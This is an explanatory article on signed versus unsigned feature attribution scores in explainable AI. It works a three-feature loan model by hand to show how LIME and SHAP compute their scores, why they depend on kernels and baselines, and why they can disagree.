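# Signed and unsigned feature explanations: what LIME, SHAP and non-negative importance scores say, and how people read them

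## What do signed and unsigned scores say about a prediction?

A feature explanation gives each input of a machine-learning model a score for its part in one of the model's outputs. Feature explanations are among the most widely used tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to help people understand how such models behave. Some methods give signed scores, where a plus or minus sign shows whether an input raised or lowered the output. Others give unsigned scores, which are never negative and show only how much an input mattered.

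A model here is a procedure that takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction. People rarely write the procedure by hand. Usually, a computer program adjusts it until its outputs fit past cases with known outcomes. Each kind of fact is a feature. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a design framework for explanations aimed at people without technical training, gives the example of an estate agent who describes a house by three features: its size, location and age. The prediction can be a number, such as the price of the house, or a class, such as "high quality" for a wine, and it need not be about the future.

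Some models are small enough to read, but a model that combines a thousand decision trees is not, and even its makers may be unable to tell why it priced one house above another. A local explanation covers a single prediction of such a model, while a global explanation summarises the model over many cases. The two can differ without either being wrong. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out that a feature can matter globally but not in a particular case, or the other way round. For example, debt may be decisive across a bank's customers but play no part in the prediction for a customer who has none.

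The same paper introduced LIME, which fits a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case and takes its scores from the simple model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the other standard method, which averages what each feature adds to the prediction over all the orders in which the features could be added. Both methods give signed scores.

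### A loan model with three features

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula

score = 40 + 30I − 20D + 10IJ

and approves anyone with 50 points or more. I stands for high income, D for existing debt and J for long employment, and each is 1 if it is true of the applicant and 0 if not. Everyone starts with 40 points. High income adds 30 and debt takes away 20. Long employment adds 10, but only for someone who also has a high income, since the product IJ is otherwise zero. Real models are a good deal messier, but a reader can check this one by hand.

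An applicant with all three, written (1,1,1), scores 40 + 30 − 20 + 10 = 60 and gets the loan. To explain that result we need something to compare it with. Take as the reference case, or baseline, an applicant with none of the three, (0,0,0), who scores 40 and does not get the loan. That leaves 20 points to account for, and a signed explanation divides them up like this:

income +35, debt −20, long employment +5.

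The scores sum to 20, the gap between 60 and 40. (Income and long employment earn the 10-point bonus jointly. It appears here as 5 points each, which is how SHAP shares it out.)

A score of this kind is a feature attribution. Its sign shows which way the feature moved this prediction relative to the reference case, and its size shows by how much. From the loan scores, a reader may conclude that high income did most to lift the applicant above the reference applicant, that debt took away 20 points, and that long employment helped a little. A reader who also knows the starting figure of 40 can calculate the final 60 and see that the applicant cleared the bar by ten points despite the debt.

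Without signs, the scores in the explanation become 35, 20 and 5. These are feature importance scores, which are never negative and show only how much each feature counted. The reader can still conclude that income counted most and that debt counted four times as much as long employment, but can't tell from the scores whether debt helped or hurt. Most people would guess correctly that it hurt, but only because of what they know about banks. Guessing is harder with less familiar features. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a study of how lay users (people without training in machine learning) work with explanations, used a model of forest types whose inputs included "hillshade". Most readers who saw an unsigned score for hillshade would have no idea which forest type it favoured.

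The unsigned loan scores add up to 60, which by coincidence is also the applicant's own score, so a reader could easily mistake 35, 20 and 5 for the parts that make it up. The applicant's score is actually the sum of the starting 40 and the three signed scores. The unsigned scores here are absolute values. Another way to remove the signs is clipping, which replaces every negative score with zero and would give the debt a score of 0.

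Both kinds of score depend on the reference case. If we compare the same applicant with someone who has a high income, no debt and long employment (1,0,1), and whose score is therefore 80, only debt separates the two people. Debt then gets −20 and income gets 0, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) makes the general point that attribution methods for neural networks give a local effect relative to a baseline, and that the baseline varies with the method.

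A feature can add nothing to one prediction, and so score zero, but still be important to the model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses black pixels as an example. If a pixel's attribution is its brightness times the weight that the model puts on it, a black pixel has brightness 0 and scores 0, however large the weight. Similarly, if a model takes 20 points off anyone who has debt, an applicant without debt gets a debt score of 0 against the reference applicant (0,0,0), whether the score is signed or unsigned.

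### What the sign is relative to

A minus sign means less of something, and explanations differ in what that something is.

The prediction in the loan example is a number, the score, and a predicted house price is also a number. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested how people read charts of SHAP scores for predicted house prices, where a positive score means a higher price. A higher price is worse for a buyer, so a positive score does not always mean a better outcome. If the bank's model had predicted the risk of default instead, debt would have had a positive sign.

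When a model sorts cases into classes, the sign of a score can stand for a named class. Ribeiro and colleagues explain a classifier that decides whether a text is about Christianity or atheism, and they colour each word's bar green or magenta to show which class the word counts towards. In *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), a model classifies people as above or below $80,000, and a negative score counts towards "less than $80,000".

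The sign can also refer to whichever class the model predicted. In another example from the LIME paper, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count for the prediction, and "no fatigue" counts against it. If the model had predicted that a patient was healthy, sneezing would count against that prediction.

These conventions can give the same fact opposite signs. A point towards "refuse" is a point away from "approve", so the debt that scores −20 towards approval scores +20 towards refusal. Another applicant, (0,1,0), has debt but neither a high income nor long employment. This person scores 20, and the bank refuses the loan. Compared with the reference case, debt lowered both applicants' scores by 20 points.

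| The sign is relative to | Debt score for (1,1,1), approved | Debt score for (0,1,0), refused |
|---|---|---|
| the numerical score | −20 | −20 |
| the class "approve" | −20 | −20 |
| the class "refuse" | +20 | +20 |
| the class the model predicted | −20 | +20 |

The bottom row is the easiest to misread. Someone who compared the two explanations without knowing the convention would think that debt hurts one applicant and helps the other.

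A sign relative to the predicted class is also of little use to a person who is trying to work out what the model predicted, as Rawshan and colleagues asked their participants to do. They define an attribution as support for or against the model's prediction, but their tutorial for participants used named classes. In the wine task, blue bars indicated influence toward "Type 2" and red bars influence toward "Type 1", so a participant could add up the two sides and name a class. If the tutorial had said only that positive bars favour "the prediction", participants could not have told from the bars which class that was.

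With two classes, a feature's scores for one class are the exact opposite of its scores for the other, because the two probabilities sum to one and whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount. With three or more classes, this is no longer true. If the bank could also pass an application to a loan officer, a feature might count against "approve" and in favour of "pass on" while leaving the probability of "refuse" unchanged. LIME therefore explains each class separately. *Explainability in Practice* (2022) describes a model that estimates electrification rates in Senegal from mobile phone data and sorts them into classes. Features based on text messages generally pushed a case towards the predicted class and away from the others, so the same feature could have a large positive or large negative score depending on which class the chart was about.

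Colour alone doesn't tell readers what a score means, because charts use colour differently. SHAP's standard charts use red for positive and blue for negative, which Collaris and colleagues found somewhat counterintuitive. The charts for the $80,000 model used green for positive and red for negative. In the wine task, red meant "Type 1" rather than an increase or decrease.

In *Improving understandability of feature contributions in model-agnostic explainable AI tools*, Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues (2022) asked participants to judge explanations of loan applications and music recommendations. Participants found explanations easier to understand when the scores were framed around the outcome that users see as good, even if the prediction was unfavourable. For a refused applicant, that would mean showing debt as −20 towards approval rather than +20 towards refusal. Labels that state the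 direction, such as "+5% eligibility", removed the effect of the framing, although positive labels still did better than negative ones. Participants judged how understandable the explanations were, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether they read them correctly. Still, the labels look like an easy way to make a bare sign clearer.

### Importance, attribution and other names

Researchers have used these names inconsistently since the papers that introduced the methods. Lundberg and Lee call the same signed score an "importance value", an "effect" and a feature attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the bars in their Christianity and atheism example as the "importance" of the words, though the bars also show direction. Later work mostly does the same. Jin and colleagues explain feature attribution in terms of "importance scores", and *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive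 Sentiment?* (2024) treats the two terms as synonyms.

Unsigned scores are also sometimes called attributions. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) examines the common practice of averaging the absolute values of a feature's local scores over a dataset, and calls the unsigned result a "global feature attribution".

Textbooks and courses distinguish feature importance from other kinds of explanation, but not always in the same way. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, classes LIME and Shapley values (the quantities that SHAP computes) as attribution methods and uses "feature importance" for global rankings of features. In this usage, importance differs from attribution in scope as well as in sign. The lecture slides *Dimensions of Interpretability*, from LMU Munich, are closer to the distinction in the loan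 example. They list SHAP and LIME under "feature effects", which have a direction and a magnitude, and use "feature importance" for relevance alone.

The two 2026 studies use "feature importance" for different kinds of scores. Collaris and colleagues use it for signed SHAP scores, and their quiz asked people whether a feature had a positive or negative impact on the price. Rawshan and colleagues use it only for clipped scores and call the signed ones "feature attribution". Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts for conveying feature importance, but the charts they tested showed signed scores, so their recommendation does not extend to clipped scores. It therefore does not contradict Rawshan and colleagues' finding that clipped scores led people into more varied ways of reasoning than signed scores did, some of them mistaken, although someone who read only the conclusions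 could think the studies disagree.

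## How does LIME compute its scores?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of a case, runs the complex model on each copy and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The scores are the coefficients of that formula. LIME uses only the complex model's outputs, so the same procedure works for a forest of decision trees and for a neural network that labels photographs.

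The surrogate model is a linear formula whose inputs are on/off features, each representing one part of the original case. In the scheme Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, a feature is 1 if an altered copy keeps that part and 0 if it does not. In a text, each feature is a word, and switching it off removes the word. In a photograph, each feature is a patch of neighbouring pixels, and switching it off turns the patch grey. The original case has every feature on. For a text, the complex model may work with something less readable, such as long lists of numbers that encode the words, but the explanation is still about words.

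LIME then draws samples. For each one, it randomly picks how many features to keep and which ones, rebuilds a full case from them and records the model's output. If the model sorts cases into classes, the output is the probability of one chosen class. The LIME software draws 5,000 samples by default for a table row and 1,000 for an image. In 2016, explaining a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

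Samples that resemble the original count for more in the fit. Each sample gets the weight

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the sample z and the original case. This function is the kernel, and σ is its width. An exact copy of the original has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows. With a large width, even very different samples count almost fully. With a small one, only near copies matter.

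Finally, LIME looks for the surrogate g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the complex model's output for a sample, z′ is the same sample written as zeros and ones, and g(z′) is the surrogate's output for it. The sum is a weighted squared error, so the surrogate must be most accurate near the original case. The last term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for a surrogate with at most K features and to infinity for any other, which limits the explanation to K features. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they first select K features with lasso, a kind of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fit those K by ordinary least squares. The current software uses ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients a little. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed in *Looking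 Deeper into Tabular LIME* that this shrinkage makes practically no difference with 5,000 samples.

### The loan example by hand

The loan model from the previous section gives

score = 40 + 30I − 20D + 10IJ

and the applicant with a high income, debt and long employment, (1,1,1), scores 60. Switching a feature off sets it to 0. With three features there are only eight possible samples, so we can use each of them once instead of drawing at random. (LIME's own sampling would not produce the eight equally often, but the simplification keeps the sums short.) The squared distance D² is the number of flipped features, so every flip multiplies a sample's weight by the same factor, q = exp(−1/σ²).

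| Sample (I, D, J) | Model's score | Features flipped | Weight | Weight if q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1,1) | 20 | 1 | q | 0.25 |
| (1,0,1) | 80 | 1 | q | 0.25 |
| (1,1,0) | 50 | 1 | q | 0.25 |
| (0,0,1) | 40 | 2 | q² | 0.06 |
| (0,1,0) | 20 | 2 | q² | 0.06 |
| (1,0,0) | 70 | 2 | q² | 0.06 |
| (0,0,0) | 40 | 3 | q³ | 0.02 |

Debt lowers the score by 20 whatever else is true of the applicant, so its coefficient is −20 for any choice of weights. Income adds 40 points for an applicant with long employment and 30 for one without. The surrogate has only one coefficient for income, and the best fit is a weighted average of the two values. Let p = 1/(1+q), the share of the total weight that falls on samples where a given feature is still on. The income coefficient is then 30 + 10p. Long employment adds 10 points with a high income and nothing without one, so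 its coefficient is 10p. The intercept, which is the surrogate's output when every feature is off, is 40 − 10p².

| | Very wide kernel (p = 0.5) | Narrower kernel (p = 0.8) | Limit of a very narrow kernel (p → 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +35 | +38 | +40 |
| Debt | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Long employment | +5 | +8 | +10 |
| Intercept | 37.5 | 33.6 | 30 |
| Surrogate's score for the applicant | 57.5 | 59.6 | 60 |

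All of these columns are correct for the same model and applicant, and only the neighbourhood differs. In the last column, each score is what the applicant would lose (or, for debt, gain) if that feature alone changed. In the first, all eight samples count equally, and the scores match SHAP's in this example. This is partly because SHAP's scores come from the same kind of regression with a different kernel, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. Whether long employment is worth 5, 8 or 10 points therefore depends on the kernel as well as on the bank's model.

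The software's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, and its kernel, as Garreau and von Luxburg write it, divides by 2σ² rather than σ². For the loan model, this makes p about 0.57 and gives scores of 35.7, −20 and 5.7, close to those from the very wide kernel. At the default width, a sample that differs from the original in every on/off feature still gets 41% of the full weight, however many features there are, so the explanation is only loosely local.

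### Why the scores need not add up

With the very wide kernel, the intercept and the three scores sum to 57.5, but the model's score for the applicant is 60. If the bank's bar were 58, the applicant would pass under the model but fail under the surrogate. More samples would not close the gap, because the fit already uses every possible case. A straight-line formula can't reproduce the joint bonus for income and employment, and the least-squares fit spreads the resulting error over all eight samples, including the applicant's.

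Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found the same thing in experiments on classification and regression tasks. They describe cases by on/off features and weight samples by the number of flips, much as in the loan example, and report that LIME "systematically deviates" from the prediction at the case it explains. Their own method forces the surrogate to match the model at that case, but LIME, without this constraint, sometimes fits the surrounding samples better on average. Which is preferable depends on what the reader wants to do. A surrogate that misses the prediction is a poor tool for working out the prediction from the scores, and Collaris and colleagues list this mismatch as a difference between LIME and SHAP.

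The limit on the number of features can widen the gap. If we allow only two features in the loan explanation and keep the very wide kernel, income and debt stay at +35 and −20, long employment disappears, and the surrogate's score for the applicant drops to 55. A feature missing from a LIME chart may therefore still have an effect that was too small to make the list.

### What the sign means

The sign of a LIME score shows whether the fitted line slopes up or down. A plus sign means that, over the weighted samples, the model's output for the class being explained tended to be higher with the feature on than with it off. The software explains class 1 by default, so if a bank coded "approve" as 0 and "refuse" as 1, debt would have a plus sign in the chart.

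In the loan example the signs are the same for every kernel, but this is not guaranteed. Suppose that long employment also cost every applicant 7 points, so that the formula became

score = 40 + 30I − 20D − 7J + 10IJ.

For our applicant, who has a high income, long employment now adds 3 points. Its LIME score is −7 + 10p, which is −2 with the very wide kernel and +1 with the narrower one. The −2 has the wrong sign for this applicant, although it is the correct average effect over all eight samples.

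Garreau and von Luxburg saw such a reversal in a model they trained on wine data, where one feature's score changed sign as they varied the width. They rightly call this worrying, since a reader can't notice it from a single chart. The risk is greater for features whose effect depends on other features. In the loan model, debt has the same effect on everyone, and its score keeps its sign and size at any width.

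### Numbers become ranges

Income in the loan example is either high or not, but most tables contain numbers such as 11.4% alcohol. By default, the software splits each numerical feature into four ranges that hold equal shares of the training data. The on/off feature is then 1 if a sample's value falls in the same range as the original's and 0 otherwise. LIME scores the range, so the chart has a bar for "alcohol above 11" rather than for alcohol.

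Suppose a model adds 3 points to a wine's quality score for each percentage point of alcohol, and the four ranges have average alcohol contents of 8.5%, 9.5%, 10.5% and 11.5%. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, for a linear model like this one, LIME's score is the model's coefficient times the average for the wine's own range minus the mean of the other three averages. For a wine in the top range, that is 3 × (11.5 − 9.5) = +6. The scores for the four ranges, from lowest to highest, are −6, −2, +2 and +6.

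So a wine in the second range gets −2 for its alcohol, even though more alcohol always raises this model's output. The minus sign is correct as a comparison with the other ranges, but it doesn't mean that alcohol lowers the score. Likewise, a plus sign on "alcohol above 11" doesn't mean that a little more alcohol would raise the score further. LIME's coefficients can be read as rates of change, as Collaris and colleagues describe them, only when the user has switched the ranges off.

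The choice of ranges has some odd effects. With five ranges instead of four, a wine in the middle range can get a score of zero because the effects of the ranges above and below it cancel out. Garreau and von Luxburg deliberately produced this result with a linear model of ten features. For a case in the middle of the data, going from four ranges to five pushed all ten scores close to zero. They also showed that two cases whose features all fall in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. In the example, wines with 11.1% and 14% alcohol would both get +6, while one with 10.9% would get +2. Some readers find such effects hard to follow. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023), people with technical training who worked with LIME or SHAP charts complained about inconsistent explanations of values.

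Ranges can still improve the surrogate's fit. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) ran LIME with and without ranges on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The median R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate captures, was about 0.55 without ranges and 0.62 with them. Steps between ranges can follow a curve that a straight line misses. Neither figure is high, so both versions of the explanations missed a good part of the model's behaviour in the sampled neighbourhood.

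### How stable are the scores?

Two runs of LIME on the same case can give different scores, because each run draws new samples. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method "fairly robust to sampling noise", but instability has since become the most frequent criticism of LIME, according to *Green LIME* (2025), a paper on choosing the samples more efficiently. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly fifty variants of LIME and classed twenty as attempts to make it more stable. It is hard to tell which of these attempts works best, because half of the variants came without code and many were compared only with the original LIME.

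Recent measurements suggest that LIME's scores vary moderately between runs. Patel explained the predictions for 120 people several times, using 5,000 samples per explanation with the ranges switched off. When Patel ordered the features by the absolute size of their scores, the median rank correlation between two LIME runs was 0.944, where 1 means the same order. For KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also relies on sampling, it was 0.997. The score for age, as a share of all the scores, varied about five times as much between LIME runs as between KernelSHAP runs. The top three features were still the same in the typical pair of runs. Patel tested only one dataset and one model, and ranking by absolute size doesn't show how often a sign flipped. Small scores are the most likely to change sign, because a little noise can push them across zero.

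Results for images are similar. *Inpainting Insights*, a 2026 paper on more realistic ways of altering photographs, reports a test with ten LIME explanations for each of 100 images. The average agreement on the ranking of the ten most important patches was 0.889, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Drawing more samples reduces this kind of instability. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the scores settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows, so a user with enough computing time can reduce the noise as far as necessary. The software also lets users fix the random seed, the number from which it generates its random draws. This makes a run repeatable but does not reduce the noise, because the scores still come from one of many possible draws. Running LIME a few times with different seeds is a better check, and a score that changes sign between runs is too unstable to act on.

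Drawing more samples does not remove the effect of the kernel width, however. The loan scores differ between kernels even without sampling. *Green LIME* describes the choice of width as still under discussion, and calls a reasonable choice "difficult, if not impossible" when the shape of the complex model is unknown, which is the usual reason for wanting an explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large width and find the default acceptable, because scores behave more predictably at large widths.

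A large width can also give a nonzero score to a feature that doesn't affect the prediction being explained. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) illustrate this in *Regional Explanations* with a model that uses different features in different regions. Suppose a bank scored employees by their income and self-employed people by their savings, with 20 points for high savings. An employee's savings would then have no effect on the bank's score. But some of LIME's samples turn the employee into a self-employed person, and savings affect the bank's score in those samples. With the very wide kernel, LIME would give the employee's savings +10, and with the narrower one +4. An even narrower kernel would bring LIME's score closer to the true value of zero, but Garreau and von Luxburg's guarantee then requires far more samples before the scores settle.

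## How does SHAP compute its scores?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from a reference prediction, adds the features of a case one at a time and credits each feature with the resulting change in the prediction. That change can depend on which features were added earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. This average is the feature's Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. A few researchers had used it to explain predictions before Lundberg and Lee built SHAP on it in 2017.

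The loan model from the earlier sections gives

score = 40 + 30I − 20D + 10IJ

and the applicant with a high income, debt and long employment scores 60. The reference applicant, who has none of the three, scores 40. Three features can be added in six orders:

| Order | Income | Debt | Long employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, employment | +30 | −20 | +10 |
| income, employment, debt | +30 | −20 | +10 |
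| debt, income, employment | +30 | −20 | +10 |
| debt, employment, income | +40 | −20 | 0 |
| employment, income, debt | +40 | −20 | 0 |
| employment, debt, income | +40 | −20 | 0 |
| Average | +35 | −20 | +5 |

In the first row, high income raises the score from 40 to 70, debt lowers it to 50, and long employment adds a bonus of 10, which applies only when income is high. In the fourth row, long employment comes before income, so it adds nothing. Income then adds 40, which is its own 30 plus the bonus. Every row sums to 20, so the averages also sum to 20, the difference between the final score of 60 and the starting score of 40.

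Listing the orders becomes hopeless with more than a few features, but many orders repeat the same step. The usual formula groups them:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have joined, so the second bracket is what feature i adds to that set. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For income, the four possible sets are no features, debt alone, employment alone, and both, which gives

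⅓ · 30 + ⅙ · 30 + ⅙ · 40 + ⅓ · 40 = 35.

### Why average over orders?

A simpler method would be to start with all the features present, remove each one in turn, and note how the score changes. For the loan applicant, this gives income +40, debt −20 and long employment +10. The total is 30, which is 10 too high because the method credits both income and employment with their full joint bonus.

The excess can be much larger in real models. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) explained the outputs of a cancer-risk calculator with SHAP and with this simpler method, called Occlusion-1. The calculator gives one fictitious patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker who has difficulty swallowing, a risk of 31.9%. Changing "difficulty swallowing" to "no" would lower her risk by 30.8 percentage points, and changing her age to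 40 would lower it by 28.7. The six effects on the chart sum to 108 points, so they can't be parts of a 31.9% risk, although each is correct as the effect of a single change.

Shapley values avoid this double counting. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores for on/off features, only Shapley values have all of these properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the scores and the reference output sum to the prediction. (This is the additivity that LIME lacks. Its surrogate gave the loan applicant 57.5 points with the very wide kernel.)
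- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the case scores zero, like debt for an applicant who has none.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's score does not fall. If the bank raised its 30 points for high income to 35, the applicant's income score would go from +35 to +40.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the proof guarantees a single set of scores only once v(S), the output for an incomplete set of features, has been fixed. There are several reasonable ways to fix it, so the proof doesn't show that each prediction has one correct set of scores, although it is sometimes read that way.

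### How SHAP removes a feature

Most models cannot run when a value such as income is missing, so SHAP fills in missing values from a background dataset, for example 100 past applicants. To find v(S), it keeps the case's own values for the features in S, copies the rest from one background row and runs the model. It repeats this for every background row and averages the outputs. The reference output is then the model's average output over the background dataset.

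Suppose the bank's background consists of two people, the reference applicant (0,0,0) with 40 points and the applicant (1,0,1) with 80. Their average is 60. Our applicant's scores for income, debt and long employment are +35, −20 and +5 against the first person, and 0, −20 and 0 against the second. SHAP averages these to get +17.5, −20 and +2.5. The averaged scores sum to zero because the applicant's 60 points equal the background average, so a chart can show long bars even when the prediction is average.

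This way of filling blanks is the interventional version of SHAP. It treats the features as if they were independent, so it can produce people who don't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The conditional version averages over the values that the missing features tend to have in cases that match this one on the features in S. The two versions agree when the features are independent, but otherwise they can differ a lot. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a very small model.

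Their example, translated to loans, has a model that awards 20 points for a high income and ignores home ownership. Half of the bank's applicants have a high income and own a home, and the other half have neither, so the average score is 10. An applicant who has both gets a score of 20. The interventional version gives income +10 and home ownership 0. In the conditional version, knowing that someone owns a home is enough to infer a high income, so home ownership alone raises the expected score from 10 to 20. Each feature gets +5, so home ownership has a plus sign even though the model never uses it.

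Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional version and used the interventional one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the better definition. They reason that a model's inputs cause its output, so to find the effect of one input we should set that input and leave the others as they were. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes the opposing view that interventional scores can mislead when features are highly correlated, and proposes a third version that allows a change in one feature to change another. This version requires knowing how the features affect each other in the world.

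Chen and colleagues, whom Patel cites, describe the dispute as whether to be "true to the model or true to the data". Janzing and colleagues seem to me to have the stronger case for someone who wants to know how a bank's model arrived at a score, even though their approach runs the model on impossible applicants.

 

The common `shap` package also uses the interventional version, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026). With this version, a nonzero score means that the model uses the feature, unless the score is only sampling noise.

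### Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP

Twenty features form more than a million sets, and each set requires running the model once for every background row, so practical versions of SHAP need a shortcut.

Kernel SHAP works for any model. It fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, and differs mainly in how it weights the samples. With M features in total, a sample with k of them on gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

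where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With ten features, a sample with one feature on has a weight of 0.1, and so does a sample with nine on. A sample with five on has a weight of only 0.0014. LIME's weights, by contrast, fall steadily as more features go off. The samples with few features on are useful to Kernel SHAP because they show what a feature does almost alone, while the samples with nearly all features on show what it adds at the end.

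For k = 0 and k = M the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. In practice, the software forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at the reference and at the case itself, and this is why the scores add up. In the loan example, the other six samples all have the same weight, and the best surrogate is

40 + 35I − 20D + 5J.

It is exactly right for four of the eight possible applicants, including ours, and 5 points too high for the other four. LIME with the very wide kernel gives the same three slopes but a lower intercept, and is off by 2.5 points for all eight applicants.

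With many features, Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of the sets, and users often keep the background small to save time. Both choices add noise. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP five times per case with 100 background rows and found that the top features often changed. In one example, a credit model rejected an applicant with high confidence. The top features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in the second.

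These results look very different from Patel's, where the rankings from two Kernel SHAP runs were almost identical. A likely reason is that Hwang and colleagues drew new background rows for each run. They stress that the background is part of the definition of the scores, so a new background changes what the scores measure as well as the noise in them. Summarising the data in a few typical rows made the runs more alike, but could move the scores far from those for the full background. A user who wants repeatable scores should fix the background and report it.

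For models made of decision trees, Tree SHAP computes exact Shapley values from the structure of the trees, without sampling feature sets. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) worked out how to do this in *Explainable AI for Trees*. Each prediction in a tree depends only on the questions along one path. The algorithm works down the tree, tracks what share of the feature sets would lead to each branch, and combines the results at the end points. Computation time grows with the number of trees, the number of end points and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with each new feature.

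An older shortcut for trees credits the features only in the order the tree tests them. In the loan example, this would be like using a single row of the table. Long employment would get +10 if the tree tested income first and 0 if it tested employment first, even though the predictions are the same. Tree SHAP removes this dependence by averaging over orders. It can also report joint effects separately. For our applicant, the scores would then be 30 for income, −20 for debt, 0 for employment and 10 for income and employment together.

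Tree SHAP still needs a rule for missing features. By default, the 2019 version followed both branches, weighted by how many training cases went down each, and it offered the interventional rule as an option. The two rules give different scores when features are correlated, so Tree SHAP's scores are exact only for the chosen rule.

### The reference can change the sign

For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its background mean. Suppose a model adds 0.01 points per unit of income, and an applicant earns 3,000. If the background mean is 2,500, income's score is 0.01 × 500 = +5. If the mean is 4,000, the score is 0.01 × (−1,000) = −10.

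More income raises this model's output for everyone, and the applicant's income is the same in both cases. The minus sign means only that the applicant earns less than the comparison group. A bank could easily produce both charts by comparing the applicant first with all its customers and then with its approved customers.

Using the mean or the median of the same data as the reference can give scores with opposite signs. A few very high earners might pull the mean income up to 3,200 while the median stays at 2,500. An applicant with an income of 3,000 then gets a score of −2 against the mean, +5 against the median and +30 against a reference income of zero. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the scores.

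The reference also affects how often each sign appears. If the reference is the median income, even a perfectly stable linear model would give income a positive score for half of the applicants and a negative score for the other half, because half earn more than the median and half earn less. This casts doubt on a finding by Pratama and Tseng (2026) in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. In their credit-risk model, the more common sign for income applied to only 53% of applicants, which they call close to a coin flip and treat as a weakness of the explanations.

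Some sign changes do reflect the model. Günther and colleagues plotted the SHAP scores for age in a model of heart disease, for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. In one of their examples, patients of nearly the same age had both positive and negative scores. The effect of age in that model depended on the patients' other features. For a fixed background, a feature's SHAP score depends on that feature alone only in an additive model, where each feature contributes separately to the output. In the loan model, the score for debt depends only on debt, but the score for income also depends on other features.

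Preparing the data differently can also change the scores. Patel replaced exact ages with the midpoints of age bands before passing them to a trained model, which changed both the case and the background. In all six versions of the test, Kernel SHAP's score for age changed by more than its usual noise. Depending on the version, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in that score while their predicted class stayed the same. LIME's raw scores changed by more than their noise in only two versions, partly because LIME's noise was greater.

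Rago and colleagues deliberately chose a healthy, non-smoking 40-year-old of the same sex as the reference for each patient. Their charts printed the reference value next to the patient's own, so a reader could see, for example, that the bar for age compared 65 with 40. This adds a few words per bar and makes the sign much easier to interpret.

### Why LIME and SHAP can disagree

LIME and SHAP charts look alike, but their bars measure different things.

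| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| A plus sign means | the surrogate's output rises when the feature goes on or, without ranges, when its value rises | the feature moved the output up from the reference, on average over orders |
| The size is | a slope of the surrogate | a share of the gap between the prediction and the reference output |
| The scores sum to | no fixed total | the prediction minus the reference output |
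| The user chooses | the kernel width and the ranges | the background and the rule for missing features |

SHAP and LIME can give opposite signs even for a linear model. For the applicant with an income of 3,000, SHAP gives income −10 when the background mean is 4,000. LIME without ranges reports the slope, often per standard deviation of the feature, as in Patel's experiment. If the standard deviation is 1,000, LIME gives income +10. Both signs are correct, since SHAP's is negative because this applicant earns less than average, and LIME's is positive because earning more would raise the applicant's score.

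LIME and SHAP can also disagree when features have joint effects. Lundberg and Lee used a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For the patient with both, fever adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes after the cough. SHAP averages these two values, so fever's score is +1. LIME gives more weight to samples close to the patient, and in most of these the cough is still present. With the narrower kernel from the previous section, LIME's score for fever is −1.4.

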